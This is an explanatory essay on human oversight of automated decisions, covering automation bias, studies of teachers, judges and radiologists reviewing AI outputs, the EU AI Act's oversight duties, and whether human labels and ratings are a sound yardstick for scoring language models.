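A reviewer who overrides 84 percent of the wrong outputs and 16 percent of the right ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a response bias of 0. A second reviewer who overrides 50 percent of the wrong outputs and 2 percent of the right ones has almost the same sensitivity but a response bias of about 1, meaning they tend to accept outputs.

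Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer, and it isn't always a mistake. If nine in ten outputs are right, a reviewer who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should override an output only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. The table shows results for this case, assuming that the strength of the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

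| Sensitivity | Final accuracy with no leaning | Wrong outputs corrected, best leaning | Right outputs overridden, best leaning | Final accuracy with best leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 4% | 0.3% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 46% | 1.8% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% | 1.3% | 96.6% |

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1 can hardly improve on the machine, and makes decisions much worse by treating both answers alike. Even a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 should let more than half of the machine's errors through. A high rate of acceptance therefore does not prove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. People are at fault when they accept the output more often than the machine's record justifies, or when they stop looking closely and so lose sensitivity. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites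 a review in which wrong machine advice raised the number of incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. The opposite fault, often called algorithm aversion, is overriding a machine more often than its record justifies.

The best leaning also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as does the best arrangement of a fast-and-frugal tree. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about risk scores for defendants. Strict judges would rather jail someone harmless than release someone dangerous, while lenient judges prefer the opposite. They call the choice of threshold normative, not empirical.

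### Experiments with wrong outputs

To measure how many wrong outputs people catch, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, and the easiest way is to create the errors themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. They told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Half of the teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8, and the rest saw one, which made it 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark, so a teacher who kept the 5 was 3 points off.

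| Error in the suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.386 | 1.586 |
| Too lenient | 1.942 | 1.818 |

For harsh marks, the AI label had an estimated effect of 0.302 points, or 22 percent of the distance under the colleague label, after adjusting for differences between teachers such as age and education. Without that adjustment, the difference between the averages is 0.2 points, or 14 percent. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. A test on all the teachers together confirmed that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. Goulas and colleagues had registered the experiment in advance.

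The label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they were still 1.4 points from the fair mark, which they could have worked out from the list. They seem to have anchored on the 5, as people did on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. In the lenient case, some may also have chosen to be generous to a weak student.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those confident with technology. It was small and not significant among their counterparts, but the researchers warn that some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers' explanation, that teachers assumed a harsh AI was competent, is also uncertain. They asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and they report both that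 the AI label raised perceived competence and that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's. On average the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, so a general distrust of AI evidently doesn't stop people from deferring to a particular output.

Unlike the teachers, reviewers rarely have everything they need to find the right answer. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment in which Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to use short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get estimates from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. Students adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones, and their adjustments lowered accuracy.

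They were also less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did, they tended to change it by less. This is the opposite of what a safety check should do. A likely reason is that the model makes its largest errors when a profile is misleading, for example when a student with poor grades is brilliant at mathematics, and anyone who reads the same profile will be misled in the same way.

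The kind of error also matters. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 members of the public to diagnose imaginary patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. They did this 60 times with each of two AI systems. One system had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other from data in which about 90 percent of the cases were dengue, a fault called class imbalance. The researchers chose the cases so that each system was right exactly half of the time.

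| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

Participants apparently noticed that something was wrong with the unbalanced system and mostly ignored its advice, even when it could have helped them. But its advice still raised the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by nearly 60 percent, while advice from the balanced system lowered them by about 20 percent. With the unbalanced system, participants also chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even before they saw the advice.

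The researchers conclude that the faulty AI reinforced people's neglect of base rates. But the study is small, and its test cases came from data with equal numbers of the three diseases, so a participant who followed the stated base rates and usually chose a cold would often have been wrong. The results are better evidence that people adopt a machine's biases than that they were already neglecting base rates.

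### Judges and radiologists at work

Judges who receive risk scores seem to defer to them less than critics fear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial, covering 1,891 cases, in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment for only some defendants. The judges' decisions matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their error rates for reoffending were not significantly different with and without the score. A match also doesn't show that a judge deferred to the recommendation, because the judge would often have made the same decision anyway.

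Judges in Virginia also often departed from an algorithm's sentencing recommendations, and its influence shrank over time. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a defendant's age, employment and marital status predicted these departures, usually towards a lighter sentence. Race also predicted departures, but Black defendants received longer sentences. Some overrides may therefore reflect prejudice, and others may reflect mercy, which a prediction of crime does not take into account.

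In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, though information about the patient's circumstances did help them. The AI alone was better than about three quarters of the radiologists, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, so they would have gained by giving its predictions more weight.

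Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose disease and health are equally likely beforehand, and a shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the odds of disease at 4 to 1. If their findings were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, but they remain 4 to 1 because both findings rest on the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a person or to the AI alone, rather than to a person with the AI's help.

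Experiments may not show what radiologists do after years with the same system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97 percent of the time when it found no clot and 84 percent of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30 percent of its flags in the first year, but only 12 percent by the second year.

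The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had stopped checking. The researchers say that their data fit both explanations. Death rates among patients hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring. In signal detection terms, the fall could come from a change in sensitivity or in response bias, and telling them apart requires knowing which flags were correct. Follow-up scans give only a hint. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag and the patient returned within 30 days, 54 percent of the new scans showed no clot according to both radiologist and AI. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have removed the clots.

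Another study of the same condition provides evidence that overrides can be good. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports on the study, which was published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* and covered 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. The radiologists and the AI disagreed in only about 2 percent of cases, and specialists who reviewed those cases sided with the radiologist 88.7 percent of the time.

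| Who reported a clot | Specialists sided with the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Only the AI | 85.6% |
| Only the radiologist | 89.8% |

This is to be expected, because the radiologists judged these scans better than the AI, which missed 15 percent of the confirmed clots. The exact share of disagreements in which the radiologist was right is less certain. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* gives earlier figures for the same scans, in which the radiologist was right in 545 of 708 disagreements, or 77 percent.

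More importantly, the specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so nobody rechecked the scan when a radiologist accepted a wrong output. The study therefore shows that the overrides were usually right, but not what share of the machine's errors the radiologists caught. A radiologist who corrected only the most obvious errors would also have an excellent record of overrides.

How well people catch errors in other scans varies with the automated system and the kind of error. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compares AI services that look for bleeding in the brain with radiologists who could see the services' results. The radiologists were right in 99.5 percent of cases and the services in 90.1 percent. The services raised a false alarm in 12.7 percent of the scans without bleeding, and the radiologists in 0.2 percent, so the radiologists evidently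 dismissed nearly all the services' false alarms.

In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could consult an AI were no more accurate at detecting broken bones than the AI alone (93.4 versus 94.1 percent of cases). The AI detected 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and they found 37 that it missed. Some errors are easier to spot than others, even within one task. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two radiologists reading a mammogram corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, 46 percent of those about small deposits and only 21 percent of those about lumps.

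### Explanations, training and planted errors

An explanation from the machine might help reviewers spot wrong outputs, but it can also make a wrong output more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients with advice from a machine. They chose significantly less accurately when the advice was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation.

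Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a study that compared two kinds of AI explanation given to doctors making diagnoses. Local explanations point to the part of the image that led to the AI's answer, and global explanations show how the AI reaches its answers in general.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
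|---|---|---|
| Local explanations | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global explanations | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Counting a right diagnosis after wrong advice as a hit and a wrong diagnosis after right advice as a false alarm, the doctors' sensitivity was low, at about 0.7 with local explanations and 0.4 with global ones. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, these doctors would be right in about 86 percent of cases with local explanations and 79 percent with global ones, so they would do worse than the AI alone. Local explanations also made the doctors trust the AI's answers more quickly, whether or not the answers were right.

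A machine can also report how confident it is, as the EDPS recommends, which can give people the further sign they need to override it. Suppose the machine is 99 percent accurate in the 70 of 100 cases where it is confident and 69 percent accurate in the other 30, so its overall accuracy is 90 percent. If a person who is right 80 percent of the time decides those 30 cases alone, overall accuracy rises to 93 percent.

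Showing the AI's confidence to a reviewer who still checks every case may not work as well. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. Participants also generally gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information.

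Reviewers trained to expect errors can still be misled by them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six imaginary cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to some physicians, chosen at random, and these physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

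Organisations could also regularly plant errors in a reviewer's ordinary work. This would show how many errors the reviewer catches, which Northwell's figures could not, and give the reviewer a reason to stay alert. It would also provide quick and clear feedback, one of the two conditions for skilled intuition. In Wharton Human AI Research's discussion, the economist Gérard Cachon argues that a better AI makes it harder to motivate workers to check carefully, since they know they will rarely find anything. If 2 in 100 outputs are wrong and a manager adds 10 planted errors to those 100, the reviewer will meet an error in about one case in nine instead of one in 50.

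But reviewers who expect more errors may also override more correct outputs, and they learn little from planted errors that don't resemble real ones. The trials with teachers and physicians used planted errors to test people, not to train them, so they don't settle whether planting errors regularly would improve checking.

Reviewers also need to want to correct the machine. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some had advice from an AI designed to be fair, and others had advice from an AI that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

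### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and health care. As far as is appropriate to the system, its overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
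- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

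The Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but awareness of a bias may not be enough to prevent it, as the physicians with 20 hours of training suggest. In-Mind calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" because it relies on people to reduce risks despite little evidence that they can. The article also cites research in which people felt more comfortable with an AI system when a person was involved, a trust that is misplaced if the person adds nothing.

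The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers doubtful, and gives an example for each.

| Doubtful assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to recognise some heart attacks |
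| Automation does not influence people's judgement | 27 radiologists reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| The person has the authority to decide | Outside advisers could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
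| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override an automatic control before two fatal crashes |
| The person has the means to override | Some managers of Polish job centres discouraged or banned changes to the system's classifications |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations misled the 220 clinicians |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's advice on cancer treatment |
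| The person knows what to do | Basque judges and police often had too little training to interpret a score for the risk of domestic violence |
| The person is able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| The person has the right intentions | Australian officials with targets for the number of debt notices sent them out without proper review |

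These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often, because the EDPS chose them as examples of failure. Several also have little to do with perception or judgement. The managers in Poland and the targets in Australia would have kept even a reviewer who recognised every error from correcting them.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to override it, and the intention to protect the people it affects. Only the information condition concerns whether a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones. An overseer could have complete freedom and good intentions and still be right in only 31 percent of disagreements with a more accurate machine.

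## Can human judgement be the yardstick for an automated decision?

We can say that a machine is right in 90 percent of cases only if we know the right answers. These came from court records in the bail research, from a list of the student's correct answers in the experiment with Greek teachers, and from specialists who reread the disputed scans in the Northwell study. If these answers contain errors, the machine's score will be wrong too.

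### Four yardsticks

| Yardstick | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Whether a released defendant comes to court | Often late or missing |
| Mechanical check | A program that verifies a mathematical proof | Available for few questions |
| Expert consensus | Several specialists' agreed reading of a scan | Experts can share an error |
| One person's intuition | A teacher's feeling that an essay deserves 7 out of 10 | Contains that person's bias and noise |

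Later outcomes are a good yardstick for predictions because they usually don't depend on anyone's opinion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call failure to appear and reoffending comparatively clear benchmarks, unlike the correctness of a legal opinion or the right size of a damages award, which no later event can settle. Even clear outcomes can be missing for some cases, since we can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended or failed to appear if released.

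A mechanical check can be better still. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, so nobody needed to know the answers beforehand. The most successful of five systems, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the problems. But human judgement still determined what the test measured, since Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and someone had to translate each one into Lean correctly.

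An automatic comparison with a human answer key is much weaker. The research group Epoch AI also runs an older benchmark, FrontierMath, whose problems expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A program compares each submitted answer with theirs. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. That was 42 percent of the original set, although its writers were experts in a field where answers are unusually clear.

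One person's intuition is usually the weakest of the four yardsticks. Kahneman and Klein say it can be trusted only when people have valid cues and quick, clear feedback. But such feedback requires outcomes, and one can usually score the machine against those instead. Without outcomes, people had little chance to develop the skill. Human labels are most useful between these extremes, when people have learned from past outcomes but new ones take a long time to arrive. For example, a radiologist who has learned from many follow-up examinations can label a new scan long before its outcome is known.

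### What a faulty yardstick costs

Suppose that people label 100 yes-or-no cases and get 10 of them wrong. Three machines then receive these scores:

| Machine | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Makes errors independently of the labellers | 90% | 82% |
| Makes exactly the labellers' errors | 90% | 100% |

If people choose between two possible answers and are right 90 percent of the time, a perfect machine scored against their labels gets only 90 percent, because it loses a point wherever a label is wrong. A second machine that is also right 90 percent of the time, but whose errors are independent of theirs, gets 82 percent. It matches the label when both are right, in 0.9 × 0.9 or 81 percent of cases, and when both are wrong, in another 1 percent, since two wrong answers must be the same when only two answers are possible. A third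 machine that simply copies the labels gets 100 percent. Human judgement is therefore a poor yardstick for a machine that improves on it.

If a is the machine's true accuracy, e is the labellers' error rate and the errors are independent, then

score = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

One can turn this round to estimate the true accuracy:

a = (score − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

Suppose human labellers get 10 percent of yes-or-no cases wrong, and a machine agrees with their labels 82 percent of the time. If its errors are independent of theirs, its true accuracy is (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 90 percent. If nothing is known about how the errors overlap, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 72 percent, if it repeats all of the labellers' errors, to 92 percent, if it repeats none. A machine can score above 90 percent only by repeating some of those errors, and one that scores 95 percent must repeat at least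 half of them.

Wrong labels have caused errors of this size in practice. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can work out medical risk scores from patients' notes. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind the labels, so the errors were not all human. Ye and colleagues had a newer model recompute the answers without seeing the originals, and concluded that at least 27 percent of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. The faulty labels made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

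This is about what one would expect, because the answers are mostly numbers and a wrong label nearly always makes a right answer look like a mistake. A model that is right 75 percent of the time would lose 0.27 × 75, or about 20 points.

Because a model had corrected labels that another model helped to make, physicians checked the corrections by recomputing 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new labels in 74 percent of cases and the original labels in 20 percent. The researchers picked the worst disagreements, so these figures don't describe the whole benchmark, but they show that the corrections were mostly improvements. Labels are also used to train models, and in an experiment by Ye and colleagues, a model trained on the corrected labels scored 13.5 points higher on cases labelled by physicians than one trained on the originals.

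### How often do experts agree?

Counting the errors in a set of labels requires a better yardstick, but disagreement between labellers gives a clue. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses data from 186 physicians who judged whether AI systems' answers to health questions met particular criteria. Typically two physicians judged each case, and in 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases the physicians did not all agree.

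If two people each make errors at a rate e, independently, they disagree on a yes-or-no case with probability

2 × e × (1 − e)

For two physicians to disagree on 22.5 percent of cases, each would have to be wrong about 13 percent of the time. A majority of three would then be wrong only about 5 percent of the time, which is the main argument for consensus over a single opinion. But this calculation assumes that every case has a right answer and that physicians don't share errors. When they share an error, they agree on the wrong label, and neither the rate of disagreement nor a majority vote will reveal the mistake.

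Dropping the harshest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. How severe physicians were in general accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in the labels, and leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent of the variation, and the other 81.8 percent depended on the particular case, the physician's reaction to it, or chance.

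Borgohain and Mariathas found one factor in physicians' disagreement that benchmark writers can change. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Physicians apparently often agree that the evidence is unclear, but fill the gaps in a badly described case differently. But these flaws explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

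High agreement can also be misleading when most answers fall into one category. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers from five language models as correct or not, and pairs of physicians agreed 84.1 percent of the time on average. For one weak model, only 13.6 percent of the answers were correct. Two people who marked 13.6 percent of its answers as correct at random would agree in 0.136² + 0.864², or 76 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

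kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians averaged 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with a score of 0.21 on a similar measure.

### Length, layout and confidence

Many developers of language models rely on people's ratings of answers to compare and train models. These raters often judge quickly, on subjects they don't know well, so one would expect them to use cues that are easier to assess than accuracy. Length is the best documented of these cues. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave in 2023 to answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100, the strongest association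 of the twelve features examined. People also considered longer answers more factual.

Votes also tend to go to longer answers and those with more bold text. On Compar:IA, a French government website, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes in *What Wins a Vote?*. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds of winning, and an extra standard deviation of bold text with 11.0 percent higher odds. These effects are small for a single vote, since 11 percent higher odds raise an even chance of winning to about 53 percent. But adjusting for all the presentation features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

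Neither study shows that the raters were wrong, because a longer answer may be more complete and a good writer may use bold text well. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with independent tests of ability. If presentation only misled people, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to the test results. Instead, the ranking's correlation with a broad index of ability fell from 0.72 to 0.64. They conclude that the data can't show whether presentation biases raters or is a real sign of quality.

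To test whether the length of an explanation affects how people judge an answer, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length while keeping the answer the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 179 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was correct after seeing a long explanation, a short one or only the answer. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Longer explanations and more confident wording both raised people's belief in the answer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

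The models in this experiment are old, but the finding is about the people judging them. Confident wording can sometimes be a useful cue. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, people were better at spotting errors. So expressions of confidence can help raters if the developer has made them match that estimate, whereas extra words did not help.

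People may also prefer advice that doesn't help them. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged claims with AI advice in different rhetorical styles. The style they liked most did not reliably improve their accuracy, but a benchmark based on their preferences would still have chosen it.

The length effect varies with who is voting and on what. On *SciArena* (2025), a site for comparing answers based on scientific literature, length had a little over half the weight it had on Chatbot Arena, a general site. The developers had put all answers into a standard format, and users preferred citations that supported the text. Users of another site, Search Arena, preferred more citations whether or not the citations supported the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, yet a difference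 in length still shifted the win rate by 21.4 percent. Raters can therefore respond to substance and to length at the same time.

### When people and language models agree

Experts' time is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to score other models. They often justify this by showing that the scoring model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In HealthBench, for example, both kinds of agreement ranged from 55 to 75 percent.

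How much such agreement proves depends on whether the two make the same errors. Take a person and a model who are each right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| Their errors | Cases in which they agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82 | 99% |
| Identical | 100 | 90% |

Two judges who share the same errors can agree more often than two whose errors are independent, yet be less likely to be right when they agree. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch, for example, could give matching readings that are both wrong. There is good reason to suspect that language models share people's errors, because they learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust many of them to people's ratings.

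In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on pairs of questions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an extra number or the order of the options. Anchors and other triggers of the kind Tversky and Kahneman studied shifted the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. When the models compared two items, 30 to 66 percent of their choices depended on which came first. On opinion questions with several options, they picked the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 36.8 percent by chance. Telling the models to ignore the order helped a lot, but similar warnings about biases of judgement slightly lowered their accuracy.

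Language models also tend to rank longer answers higher, as people do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better in one set of questions and 3 places better in another, which had six-turn conversations. As with human votes, some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank.

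*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the wheel-of-fortune experiment on six small, older models, using the same numbers, 10 and 65. The original question may have been in the models' training text, so the overall results are based on new questions, such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. The higher number mostly raised the estimates, by amounts that varied greatly between models.

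The causes of these weaknesses in models may well differ from those in people. For scoring, the causes matter less than whether people and models make errors on the same cases, which none of these three studies measured directly. The studies show that both have the same kinds of weakness, so agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy. Testing both on cases with known answers would give stronger evidence, as would showing them a long and a short version of the same answer to see whether both change their scores.

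### Questions of value

A court can learn from its records how often defendants with a certain risk score fail to appear, but not how high a risk justifies jail. Human judgement helps determine the right answer to such questions, rather than only estimating it. For example, whether a patient should accept a dangerous operation for the chance of a longer life depends partly on the patient's own considered preference. This is the best case for using human judgement as the yardstick, but it is still necessary to find out what people value.

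Experts may not even agree on which values are at stake. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked whether each option in 50 clinical cases promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark 59 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all. In 17 percent of disagreements, or about 7 percent of all comparisons, one physician thought an option promoted a value and the other thought it violated that value.

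People's stated values also only partly match their choices. Before rating any answers, the participants in Chen and colleagues' data said how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them. Those who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people saw as strong in it. But on average they gave no more weight to the text features meant to measure it. The survey did not ask about length, the feature that participants rewarded most. A benchmark based on what people say they want would therefore rank answers differently from one based on their ratings.

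The most famous conflict comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. In one group, 72 percent chose the certain programme when they read that it would save 200 people. In another group, 22 percent chose it when they read that 400 would die. If the groups were alike, the wording changed the choice of at least half of people. If these choices were the benchmark, a machine that recommended the certain programme would agree with most people under the first wording and disagree with most people under the second, even though its advice and the number of deaths would be the same.

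One reply, which Gigerenzer supports, is that some people took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the values never conflicted and the benchmark was badly worded. This is a good reason to describe options completely, but it doesn't help with existing benchmarks, whose writers may not have noticed they were choosing a frame.

Others, such as defenders of reflective equilibrium, would trust only considered judgements. They start from a person's first reaction to one wording of a problem, but their yardstick is what the person thinks after seeing both wordings. This is an improvement, but it doesn't always produce an answer. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people were puzzled when they saw that their own answers conflicted. After rereading the problem, these people still wanted the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent.

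The two programmes are also equally good on average, which leaves little but the wording to decide the choice, so the wording can easily tip it. Nobody has shown that wording would make most people prefer saving 200 lives for certain to saving 400 for certain. The framing effect therefore does not discredit every intuition about values, but it is a reason to use only those that stay the same when the question is reworded, and to accept either answer where they change.

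### Checking a human benchmark

These points suggest five steps for deciding whether human judgement is a sound benchmark. The steps can be applied, for example, to a tool that recommends whether defendants should await trial at home or in jail, in a court that may consider only the risk that defendants will fail to appear.

1. Separate questions of fact from questions of value. How likely a defendant is to miss court is a question of fact. How high a risk justifies jail is a question of value.

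2. Use a later outcome or a mechanical check wherever there is one. Court records show which released defendants appeared, so they should be the yardstick for the tool's predictions, with allowance for those who were never released. The records also show how well calibrated the tool is, which very few studies of such tools report, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. Judges' past decisions would be a poor yardstick, since a tool that copied them would get full marks for their mistakes.

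3. Where only people can supply the answer, have several of them label the same cases separately, before they see the machine's answer. Suppose that the court doesn't want to count absences with a good excuse, and clerks must judge the excuses from the files. If two clerks disagree on 18 percent of files, each is probably wrong on about 10 percent, or more if they share errors. A tool that scores 97 percent against one clerk is then partly copying that clerk's mistakes.

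4. Change things that should not matter. The court could give some clerks a long summary of a file and others a short one with the same facts. If the longer summaries lead to more accepted excuses, the labels are not ready for use.

5. Put questions of value to people with the authority to answer them, in more than one wording. Lawmakers could say whether to jail defendants of whom 60 in 100 would appear, and later whether to jail those of whom 40 in 100 would not. Suppose that under both wordings they would release everyone below a 30 percent risk and jail everyone above 70 percent, but that their answers in between depend on the wording. Their judgement is then a sound benchmark for the low and high risks. For the rest there is no right answer to score the tool against until the lawmakers settle on a threshold and give their reasons for it.
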